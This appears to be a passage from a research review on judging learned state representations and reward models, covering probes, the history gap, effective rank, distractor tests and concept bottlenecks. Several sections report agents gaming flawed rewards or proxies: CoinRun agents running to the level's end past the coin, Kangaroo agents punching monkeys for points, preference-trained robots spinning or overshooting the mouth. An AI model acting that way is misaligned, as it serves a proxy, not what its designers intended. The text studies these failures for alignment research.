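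Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of how relevant features are to safety with human ratings. On 500 randomly chosen features, the two ratings were identical more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points. Ratings varied widely across these features, so chance alone would produce far less agreement. This supports GPT-4o's safety ratings, but judging whether a feature is relevant to safety is easier than naming what it means.

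The software library *reward-lens* (2026) calculates how much each feature contributes to an existing reward model's score. If the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state with weights $w$, each feature adds $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$. The autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, so the features don't account for a small part of the variation in reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used such features to trace unstable preferences to reward models that rely too heavily on unstable features.

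### Do the features match what people say?

People's reasons are easier to study in the preference data than in a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven data sets of choices between two responses, made mostly by people. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two responses. It had only 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. To name each feature, GPT-5 compared five pairs in which that feature was strong. A smaller model then applied each name to 300 new pairs, and the researchers dropped names that didn't predict where the feature was active.

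The regression of people's choices on the features also includes the difference in length, so a feature does not appear to affect choices merely because it is more common in longer answers. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, responses that refuse a request win 31 percentage points less often, and responses with headings, lists and bold type win 19 points more often. Reddit users favour informal language.

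A simple model using only the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues calculate that this is 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The listed features don't account for the remaining third. The data sets exclude mathematics, coding and other questions with a correct answer. The unexplained share would probably be larger on those questions, because the features come from text summaries that are unlikely to capture correctness.

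In one of the data sets, some annotators had written down why they preferred a response. Movva and colleagues had a language model judge whether 5,000 of these explanations matched any of the active features, and it found a match for 60.4%. With four randomly chosen inactive features, it still found a match for 33.3%, which shows how easily a brief explanation can match a broad description. The difference of 27 points is good evidence that the features capture some of people's reasons. The other 40% of explanations could reflect missing features or people who misdescribed their own choices, and this test doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

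Three outside machine learning researchers also judged the 47 features that significantly predicted choices, rating all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. These ratings test whether the descriptions make sense to experts, but they are weaker evidence that the annotators had those features in mind. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) splits a reward model into 20 specialised parts, describes each part by the examples it handles most, and checks whether people find these groupings coherent.

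Movva and colleagues also tested whether the refusal feature mattered by changing the data. They used the feature to find LMArena pairs in which visitors had preferred a harmful response to a refusal, and relabelled those pairs. A reward model trained on the relabelled data scored 37% higher on safety, with no loss in overall performance.

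## How can a learned state be judged when the true state is unknown?

In most real tasks the true states are unknown, and a list of human features may be incomplete. A researcher can still judge a learned state indirectly, from rewards, actions, recordings or the codes themselves. Two faulty encoders for the courier help test these indirect measures. The *parcel encoder* records only whether there is a parcel, and the *cell encoder* records only the cell. Predicting reward requires both pieces of information, so a good measure should reject both encoders. Most of the measures below can give at least one of them a perfect score.

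### Return with the frozen state

The most common measure, according to Echchahed and Castro, is how much reward an agent earns when trained on the learned state. Freezing the encoder before this training makes the result depend more on the state and less on what the agent learns later. A high return shows that the state contains enough information to choose good actions.

A high return doesn't show that the state can predict reward. The parcel encoder earns the highest possible return, but when a courier following the best policy has a parcel, it is equally often in each of the three cells, so the encoder can only predict a one-in-three chance of reward on the next step.

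A low return is also ambiguous, because the state may lack necessary information or the learning algorithm may have used the state poorly. Results vary so much between runs that a fair comparison needs many runs.

### Probes for reward and expert actions

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for a substitute that takes less computation. They trained encoders on recordings of nine Atari games without using the rewards, froze the encoders, and trained two linear probes on each. One probe predicts whether a reward occurs in a given frame, and the other predicts which action a fully trained agent took there. A reward probe takes about ten minutes. Training an agent takes 8 to 12 hours, and they trained ten per game, which takes roughly 600 times as much computation as the probe.

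The reward probe's F1 score was a good guide to how well agents later played. Across the nine encoders in the published results, F1 ranged from 52.7 to 70.3, and the agents' scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.96, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The rank correlation between F1 and agent score works out at 0.93. For the action probe, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.39 or 0.57, depending on how they average over games. Small differences in the reward probe's F1 are a poor guide to play, though. An encoder with an F1 of 69.0 led to an agent score of 0.58, while one with 67.7 led to 0.83.

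Both probes can miss differences between states that affect later rewards. Suppose a courier's encoder has three codes: "parcel in cell 3", "parcel elsewhere" and "no parcel". On recordings of the best policy, a probe can predict both the next reward and the next action from these codes without error. Yet the encoder gives cells 1 and 2 the same code when there is a parcel, though they are at different distances from the reward. Using the probe to predict rewards several steps ahead, after various recorded action sequences, would reveal this problem.

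The reward probe is also useless when its task is too easy. If rewarded frames look completely different from the rest, even an untrained encoder scores high, and the differences between encoders' scores are mostly noise.

### The history gap

None of these measures asks directly whether the encoder has thrown away something that helps to predict reward. The *history gap* does. Let $h$ be the history, $z$ the learned state and $a$ the action, and let $r$ and $z'$ be the next reward and the next learned state. The gap is

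$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r, z' \mid h, a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r, z' \mid z, a)\big]$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the history adds nothing to the forecast. *Informed POMDP* (2023) derives a training objective from a similar condition, in which extra information available during training replaces $z'$. The VIBES objective also contains a history gap.

Nobody has the true probabilities, so a researcher trains two predictors, one on the state alone and one that also receives the history, and compares them on new recordings. Both will fall somewhat short of the best possible forecast, so

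$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{shortfall of the state's predictor} - \text{shortfall of the history's predictor}$$

A predictor that uses the state can therefore create a gap even when the state is sufficient, if the predictor is poor, and a poor predictor that uses the history can hide a real gap. The history predictor should receive the raw observations rather than the encoder's earlier outputs, because an encoder that always drops the traffic light will have left it out of those outputs too.

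In *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, Huang (2026) tried a simple version of this test on a stream of zeros and ones in which the last two digits determine the probability of the next. The test forecasts from both the current and previous learned states and measures how much the squared error falls compared with using the current state alone.

| Learned state | Fall in error | Information stored about the history |
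|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 0.1139 | 0.68 |
| Last two digits | About 0 | 1.34 |
| Last three digits | About 0 | 1.74 |

The test rejects the state that is too small but accepts the other two, so it can't detect that the third digit is unnecessary. To find the smallest sufficient state, Huang added a penalty for stored information and checked all 4,140 ways to group the eight possible three-digit histories. At every penalty weight tested from just above zero up to 0.014, the best grouping kept exactly the last two digits, but at 0.015 it was too coarse. The right weight would be hard to guess in a real task.

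### Why a gap of zero proves little

Even with perfect predictors, the gap can fail to reveal that an encoder has lost information if the recordings are unsuitable. When a courier moves at random, it carries a parcel on a third of its right moves from cell 3. The cell alone allows only a forecast of 1/3, while the history shows which moves will be rewarded, so the cell encoder's gap is 0.92 bits for each of these moves. The best courier goes right from cell 3 only when it has a parcel, so in recordings of that courier the cell and the action together predict both the reward and the next cell perfectly. The gap is then exactly zero, although the encoder still omits whether the courier has a parcel, and an agent that relied on it could not follow the best policy.

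Recordings of random play can also hide a missing variable that recordings of a trained agent reveal. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) hid the two velocities in CartPole and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two earlier observations helped to predict the next one. The score was 0.42 on recordings of a trained agent but 0.002 on recordings of random play. Yet an agent without the velocities earned 43 points instead of 500, while an agent without them that also received the two earlier observations earned 500. Testing on both kinds of recording is therefore safest.

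Mysore's score also responded inconsistently to noise that carried over from one step to the next in the observations. As the carry-over grew, the score rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm and fell in 8. The method first removes whatever a flexible model can predict from the current observation, then looks for a linear effect of the history on what remains. Mysore thinks the flexible model absorbed the noise, leaving no effect of the history to detect. The true gap may also have shrunk, because more carry-over made the noise larger, and when such noise dominates the observation, its latest value contains nearly all the available information about its next value.

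*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, 2024) checks whether a learned state is complete by comparing two estimates of its value. The first adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next learned state, which assumes that the learned state is all that matters. The second averages the observed returns that followed the state. The two estimates agree if the state is complete, and almost always differ in a broad class of environments where it isn't.

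For the cell encoder, on the same recordings of the best courier that gave a history gap of zero, the estimates are clearly different:

| Cell | Value via the next state | Average actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 2.02 |

The check works here because the recorded actions depended on the parcel. For the same reason, it could raise a false alarm if the recorded courier reacted to a wall colour that stayed the same for a long time. On recordings of "always go left", which never earns anything, both estimates are zero, so the check finds nothing.

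Better predictors and recordings cannot remove a more basic limit. The history gap is one example of a test of whether one variable adds information about another once a third is known. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that if all the variables are continuous and such a test keeps its false alarms to 5% in *every* case where nothing is missing, then it detects missing information at most 5% of the time in every case where something is missing.

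To see why, imagine a state that stores the parcel in the twentieth decimal place of a number. The state is sufficient, but no predictor could learn to read the parcel from it with a realistic amount of data, so no test can distinguish it from a state that omits the parcel. A test that correctly accepts the first state will therefore also accept the second, which is insufficient. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) calls such indistinguishable cases blind spots.

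Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, studied tests whose false alarm rate only has to be right eventually, as the data grow. For every such test, there is still some case of missing information that it hardly ever detects. But there is also a test that eventually detects every dependence above a chosen size. Large omissions can therefore be detected with enough data, though the result doesn't show how much data is needed.

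These theorems allow the relationship between codes and futures to be arbitrarily irregular. A researcher who assumes that similar codes lead to similar futures can do much better, and the problem disappears for a state with a handful of codes, like the courier's. It also helps to run the test on a state that is known to be missing information, as Mysore did by hiding velocities. If the test fails to detect the omission, a zero on the real state is no evidence that the state is complete. If the test does detect it, a zero is decent evidence that nothing of similar size and kind is missing, at least in situations like the recorded ones.

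### Effective rank

Some statistics need only the codes. The best known is the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the codes vary. Stack the codes of many observations in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure the spread in each direction. If $p_i$ is the share of the total that belongs to direction $i$, then the effective rank, as *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) defines it, is

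$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Four equal directions give 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

A very low rank is a useful sign of collapse. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it reliably identifies agents that have learned too little from a fixed set of recordings. In the Atari experiments of *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, no agent with collapsed features made any progress. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) tracked rank and score during training on nine Atari games. Both started low, then rose, and at some learning rates both collapsed at the end.

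Rank is a poor guide to the quality of a learned state unless the state has collapsed. The courier's single number $d$, the number of steps to the next reward, has the lowest possible rank and is fully sufficient. Appending a hundred random numbers would greatly raise the rank without adding useful information. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) makes the same point about a maze, where an encoder could reach full rank by keeping the two coordinates and amplifying some irrelevant features.

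*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) damaged a language model by training it on duplicated data, and one version of the effective rank rose by about 100, compared with 2 in healthy training. Under a different kind of damage, that version fell in all three runs, while a variant that first subtracts the average code rose in two of them. On one healthy model, two statistics both called effective rank were 120 and 1.06, so anyone who reports an effective rank should specify which statistic they used.

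### Neighbours and repeated runs

Another way to examine the codes is to pick an observation and see what it has in common with its neighbours, the observations with the most similar codes. This is easy to do by eye with pictures, but people tend to notice the similarities they hope for, so it is better to count how often neighbours share a feature. Freed and colleagues counted how often neighbours showed the same background room. They left out frames from the same episode because consecutive frames are nearly identical and would have dominated the result.

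A low count shows that the state largely ignores the room. The state may still keep nothing useful, since an encoder that outputs pure noise would also get a low count. So the researcher should also count how often neighbours earn the same rewards after the same actions. This second count can still underrate a good state if situations that require different actions have nearby codes. In the courier's $d$, the codes 3 (cell 1 with a parcel) and 4 (cell 2 without one) are distinct but adjacent, though they require opposite moves.

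Comparing several training runs tests a learned state without labels. The experimenter trains the encoder from different random starting weights, gives every version the same pairs of observations, and records how often two versions agree on whether the observations in a pair belong to the same state. The numbers in the codes can differ, since only the grouping matters. The coarsest sufficient grouping is unique, so if two runs disagree, at least one has missed it. That run may have lost information needed to predict reward, or it may have kept an irrelevant detail such as the wall's colour.

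Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, because runs with the same data and training objective can fail in the same way. In one of Huang's experiments, the encoder had to discover the four hidden states of a simulated process. With part of the training objective removed, four of five runs put everything into a single state, so they agreed perfectly while failing to distinguish any of the hidden states.

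### Adding distractors

If a state ignores what doesn't matter, then changing the background should leave the code alone. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, turned this into a score. Take an observation from the agent's own play. Let $P$ be the average distance between its code and the codes of the same situation with different distractors, and let $N$ be the average distance to the codes of other observations from the same play. The *denoising factor* is

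$$\frac{N - P}{N + P}$$

The score is 0.6 if $P = 1$ and $N = 4$. It is 1 when distractors have no effect and 0 when a new background moves the code as far as a new situation does. The score depends on which situations the agent visits, so encoders can be compared only on data from similar policies. Measuring it also requires changing the distractor while keeping everything else the same, which is much harder on a real road than in a simulator.

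Both faulty courier encoders get a perfect denoising factor of 1 because neither responds to the wall. It measures only whether the state drops irrelevant information, so a second metric is needed to check that the state keeps what is relevant.

Luo and colleagues used the score and the return to compare five methods that learn bisimulation-like distances with two simpler agents, across 370 combinations of task and noise. One of the simpler agents, DeepMDP, just predicts its reward and its next learned state. Three of the results matter for anyone who evaluates a state:

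- Greyscale videos in the background, a standard test in this field, were hardly harder than a clean background. Random noise in every pixel was the hardest of the six backgrounds. A good score on greyscale video is thus weak evidence of robustness.
- Much of the success of the best distance method on tasks without images came from other ingredients, namely next-state prediction and rescaling of the codes. When DeepMDP received a similar rescaling, its return on one difficult task rose from 168 to 926, compared with 885 for that method.
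- Encoders trained only on the distances filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict the next state. Adding the distances to next-state prediction generally didn't help.

A return on its own would have credited the distances with improvements that came from elsewhere.

Artificial distractors are also easier to ignore than real ones. A video behind a simulated robot has nothing to do with the task, whereas on a road the brake lights ahead usually come on when the traffic light turns red. Bastankhah and colleagues found that an encoder can pass with noise that is resampled at every step and fail with noise that persists, so it makes sense to test both.

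### Practising where the true state is known

Researchers can also try a method in a simulator, where they know the true state, and then apply it to a task where they don't. Echchahed and Castro describe one suitable score, the average squared difference between each observation's true state and the true states of its nearest neighbours in the learned state space.

Failures are the simulation results most likely to carry over to real settings. A method that fails to capture a small ball in its state in a clean simulation will probably not do better with a real camera. Simulators are also useful for testing which of the other measures work, as Huang did for the history gap using digits. Proofs apply to a real setting only as far as their assumptions hold there.

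Scores from a simulator don't carry over to settings where the true state is unknown, because in a simulator the recordings can cover every situation, the rewards are exact, and the designer has usually chosen variables that are easy to separate. Some evidence of how much this matters comes from a neighbouring field, the search for *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) checked how often the worse of two candidate circuits scored better on all of three standard measures. For circuits that search methods had found, this happened in 6.7% of comparisons on partly artificial models with known computations, and in 8.5% on language models trained in the ordinary way. The difference is modest, but it means that anyone who relied on the artificial models would underestimate how often the measures are wrong on ordinary ones.

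A compromise is to plant a known variable in the real task. For example, a lamp in a warehouse could signal that the next delivery earns double the reward. The researcher then knows one variable that a reward-sufficient state must contain, and can check whether the encoder represents it. The lamp is probably easier to learn than the variables nobody has thought of, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

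### Can the separate variables be recovered?

All the measures so far concern what information the state contains. People often also want the state to be *disentangled*, meaning that each number stands for one real variable. This can't be guaranteed without labels. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that if the true variables are independent, they can be mixed in infinitely many ways that produce the same observations with the same probabilities.

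Suppose, for example, that a car's east–west and north–south coordinates are independent and follow the same bell curve. The two diagonal coordinates are then also independent and follow that curve, so nothing in a collection of photographs favours one pair over the other. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. Chance and settings affected the results more than the choice of method.

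The state can still be sufficient, because the diagonal coordinates locate the car just as well. But no score based on the observations alone can confirm that a particular number in the state represents the parcel.

Later work avoids the theorem by adding assumptions. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues assumed that the learner also sees a second variable, such as a label or the time, which changes the distributions of the hidden variables in enough different ways. The same year, Locatello and colleagues used pairs of images in which some of the variables stay the same. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because the agent can act, so Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, and Reizinger and colleagues, could instead make assumptions about how actions or skills change the true state.

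These assumptions are about variables that nobody can observe, so they are hard to check, and they can fail even in a world as small as the courier's.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the frozen state | Many full training runs | Full marks for a state that only supports the best action |
| Reward probe | Recorded rewards | Ignores whatever affects only later rewards |
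| Expert-action probe | Recordings of a good agent | Ignores whatever doesn't change the expert's choice |
| History gap | Raw histories with varied actions, and a strong predictor | Zero because the predictor or the recordings are too weak |
| Two value estimates | Rewards under one policy | Zero when that policy earns nothing |
| Effective rank | The codes | Rises with irrelevant features |
| Nearest neighbours | The codes, and a label for whatever should or shouldn't matter | Can look good for a state that has lost nearly everything |
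| Agreement between runs | Several trained encoders | All the runs make the same mistake |
| Denoising factor | Control over the distractors | Full marks for a state that has also dropped something relevant |
| Test with a known state | A simulator | The real task is harder in ways the simulator leaves out |

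## When the learned state and the human list disagree, which is at fault?

Suppose the courier's world also had a lamp that is lit exactly when the courier has a parcel. An encoder could store whether the lamp is lit, instead of whether the courier has a parcel, and still predict every reward. A probe for the parcel would also score perfectly, because the two always coincide. But if the bulb burned out, the learned state would indicate no parcel even when the courier had one, and the courier would pass up a delivery it could have made.

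The training data caused this mismatch, because nothing in them separates the lamp from the parcel. A mismatch can also come from a bad list, a bad reward or a bad test. Each cause predicts a different result for some experiment.

| Mismatch | Possible cause | Experiment | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed feature is missing | It doesn't affect reward | Change only this feature and repeat the same actions | Rewards stay the same, and people don't mind |
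| | Another variable stood in for it | Vary the two independently | The agent follows the stand-in |
| | The reward omits something people care about | Add it to the reward and retrain | The feature appears in the state |
| | The probe is too weak | Change only this feature in the observation | The agent's outputs change although the probe found nothing |
| The state has an unlisted feature | It is a misleading cue | Retrain on data where the cue often fails | The agent stops relying on it |
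| | The state isn't minimal | Remove the feature from the state | Reward forecasts stay as good, even in new situations |
| | People lack the knowledge | Teach the feature to people | They do better on new cases |

Experiments on the agent alone cannot distinguish an irrelevant feature from one that the reward wrongly omits, because in both cases the reward doesn't change with the feature. Researchers have to ask people whether they care about the feature.

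Weak probe results are also easy to misread. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift away from human concepts, but the deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read. Testing the network on pairs of positions that differ in little except the concept would help to decide between these explanations. If its choice of move changes, information about the concept must have passed through the deeper layers.

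### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

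The agents learned with PPO, so they had a value estimate as well as a policy. The value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned "go right" as its stand-in for the coin, while the value estimate had learned "be at the wall", so a researcher who tested only one of these outputs would have been wrong about the other.

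A score for collecting coins can hide the problem, since the coin often lies on the agent's path. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the score is weak evidence of even partial success.

More varied training data fixed much of this. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved goal generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But a little variety wasn't enough in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner. The agents kept heading for that corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

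*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) chooses the levels more deliberately, by selecting those where the agent has high regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that runs to the exit has high regret on levels where the coin is far from the exit, so the method will keep selecting such levels. In small grid worlds, this made agents more robust than training on randomly generated levels, though it didn't always find the ideal policy. The method can only select levels that the generator can produce.

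Adding the unusual levels later may work less well than mixing them in from the start. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them again on another object. After the second round, the agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents' attraction to it grew stronger and they learned less about the new features. An agent that already runs to the exit might therefore learn about coins more slowly than an untrained one.

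It is hard to predict which stand-in an agent will pick. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, though, shape generally had more influence than colour.

### The opponent's paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents playing Pong used the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, which nobody seems to have noticed before. The agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects, compute named relations between them such as distance and speed, and choose an action with a decision tree that anyone can follow to see what decided a move. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the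 ball.

This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. In recordings of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle more dependable than the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. SCoBots and ordinary deep networks both dropped to the level of random play. The ordinary networks' play had looked sensible because importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles. Hiding the paddle also produces an image unlike those in training, which alone could disrupt a network's play. They therefore ran another variant in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, which breaks the correlation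 while keeping the image normal.

Deleting the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects fixed the problem. Agents trained without it could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent.

Other Atari games seem to show the same pattern as Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. People coped with the changes, but the agents' performance dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs.

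### Is the extra feature dispensable?

The SCoBots results also show why it helps to test a feature by removing it before calling it unnecessary. Delfosse and colleagues deleted whatever they considered unimportant in each game. The average score rose from 1,055 to 2,411 in Seaquest but fell from 97 to 69 in Boxing, though a person who looked only at the list would probably have approved both sets of deletions. The Boxing score may have fallen because the deletions included each object's previous position, without which it is hard to tell how the opponent is moving.

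### When the reward is at fault

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Agents learn to punch monkeys on the bottom floor instead, because that earns more points. An agent that plays this way has little need for the joey's position, however much extra data it gets.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level every time. Their state may still leave out the joey, because an agent could earn all of the extra reward by learning the route. The published code for that reward never refers to the joey. It rewards the agent for climbing, and for moving left on some floors and right on others. Moving the joey to another place would show whether the agents' state includes it.

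Fixing a reward can also create a new gap. In a skiing game, the same researchers first rewarded the agent for being close to the flags it was meant to ski between. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so they added a reward for speed.

### Learning the reward from preferences

A reward model trained on people's preferences between behaviours can pick up misleading cues. Tien, He and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They generated the preferences from a known reward, so they could check what the model had got wrong. Each model learned from 52,326 comparisons.

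| Task | Model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of a robot trained on the learned reward | Success of a robot trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots had learned to do well on the learned reward. In all three tasks, they scored higher on it than the robots trained on the true reward did. The problem was that the comparisons didn't include anything like the behaviour they discovered.

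In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly more common in good examples, and the robot ended up folding its arm and spinning. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, whose problem was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Nearly all the examples approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction is always better, and the robot carried it past the mouth towards the back of the head. Comparing the model's features with a human list would have found no disagreement, because any human list would also include the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

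Another experiment hid the food from the feeding robot. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, because moving the spoon carefully is enough. When the reward model couldn't see the food either, success fell to 4%, compared with 97% when it could. The policy therefore doesn't need to see the food, even though the reward model needs it to learn what people want.

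Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with more data, a larger model and every relevant input. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The inputs already contained this information, but the model couldn't combine them to extract it. A human list can help by supplying such features.

Later work tries to specify which cues the model should ignore. For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates what should affect the reward from features such as response length and style. A finished answer can similarly pass for good reasoning. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a second network to predict, from the learned state, which objective the person was judging by, as a proxy for the type of prompt. The encoder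 is trained to prevent this prediction.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people give a reason, such as "avoids collisions", with each preference. The resulting reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as earlier methods when the situation changed, and policies did up to twice as well on new tasks. Asking for reasons is easier than varying two features independently, and can substitute for it as long as people know why they made their choices.

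### Knowledge that people lack

An unlisted feature could also be something the agent has learned and people haven't. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this by teaching people concepts found in AlphaZero.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred with those along a worse one. A concept, in their sense, is a direction in the activations along which the preferred continuation scores higher at every step, and they looked for directions that involve as few neurons as possible. Two filters followed:

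- *Teachability:* they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. The requirement that the student should not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Novelty:* they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than activations from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

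Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

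Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain per concept of 0.85 puzzles, with a standard error of 0.12. With five concepts showing no improvement, the standard error has to be at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but less certain than reported.

It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up the particular concepts, or just the general lesson that AlphaZero often plays strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for unobvious ideas. The experiment with the weaker AlphaZero controlled for this possibility by training some students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. The grandmaster study had no such control group.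 Students trained on a concept also got better at random positions, so part of the benefit was general.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, in which people look at new positions and say whether the concept is present. People can learn from stronger machines in a looser sense. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 evidence that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared.

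### Name the features first or translate afterwards?

Some researchers would avoid these disagreements by making the agent act through a layer of features that people have named, usually called a *concept bottleneck*. This is the forcing half of Armstrong's proposal. The Pong agents are the best example of its benefits, since their designers could see the mistake and fix it by deleting one item.

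Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots do at least as well as deep networks on all nine games they tried, which addresses the worry that the agent will play worse. The table gives average scores for five of those games, without any human deletions or extra rewards.

| Game | SCoBot | Deep network, same conditions | Deep network, older version of the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
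| Boxing | 97 | 90 | 99.5 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 837 | 1,262 |

The last column makes the result less impressive. The older version is easier, because the newer one repeats the previous action a quarter of the time whatever the agent chooses. But the deep networks in the middle column also trained without reward clipping, a standard aid that limits the size of rewards, so they may have been weak baselines, particularly on Asterix and Kangaroo. The SCoBots received nearly perfect object positions from the console's memory. With simulated detection errors, a version that chose actions with a neural network did noticeably worse only on Kangaroo.

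*Prism* (2026) also found no measurable loss of performance when it added a bottleneck to agents that play Go. Its agent won every game against the program GnuGo. How often a concept is active is evidently a poor guide to how much the agent's success depends on it. When the experimenters replaced the agent's moves with random ones wherever a concept called C16 was active, in 15.4% of positions, it won only 51.8% of games. Randomizing its moves wherever the most common concept was active, in 33.0% of positions, lowered its win rate by only 9.4 points.

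A bottleneck can be harder to interpret than its labels suggest. Raman and colleagues trained networks to recognise each concept with at least 95% accuracy in most cases, and 85% for the velocities in CartPole. To preserve information, they passed on the networks' raw scores instead of a plain yes or no. A score for "the ball is close" could easily reveal how close the ball is, so the policy may use more information than the label describes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists such leakage as an open problem and calls for more studies of whether bottlenecks help the people who use them.

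The alternative is to let the agent learn whatever state it likes and translate it later. This doesn't limit performance during training, and the agent can learn features that no person would have listed. But the translation can be wrong without anyone noticing, as the importance maps in Pong were. Explanations in plain English have the same weakness. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models on explaining why an engine prefers one move to another, and found that the models often relied on surface observations that didn't carry over to other positions.

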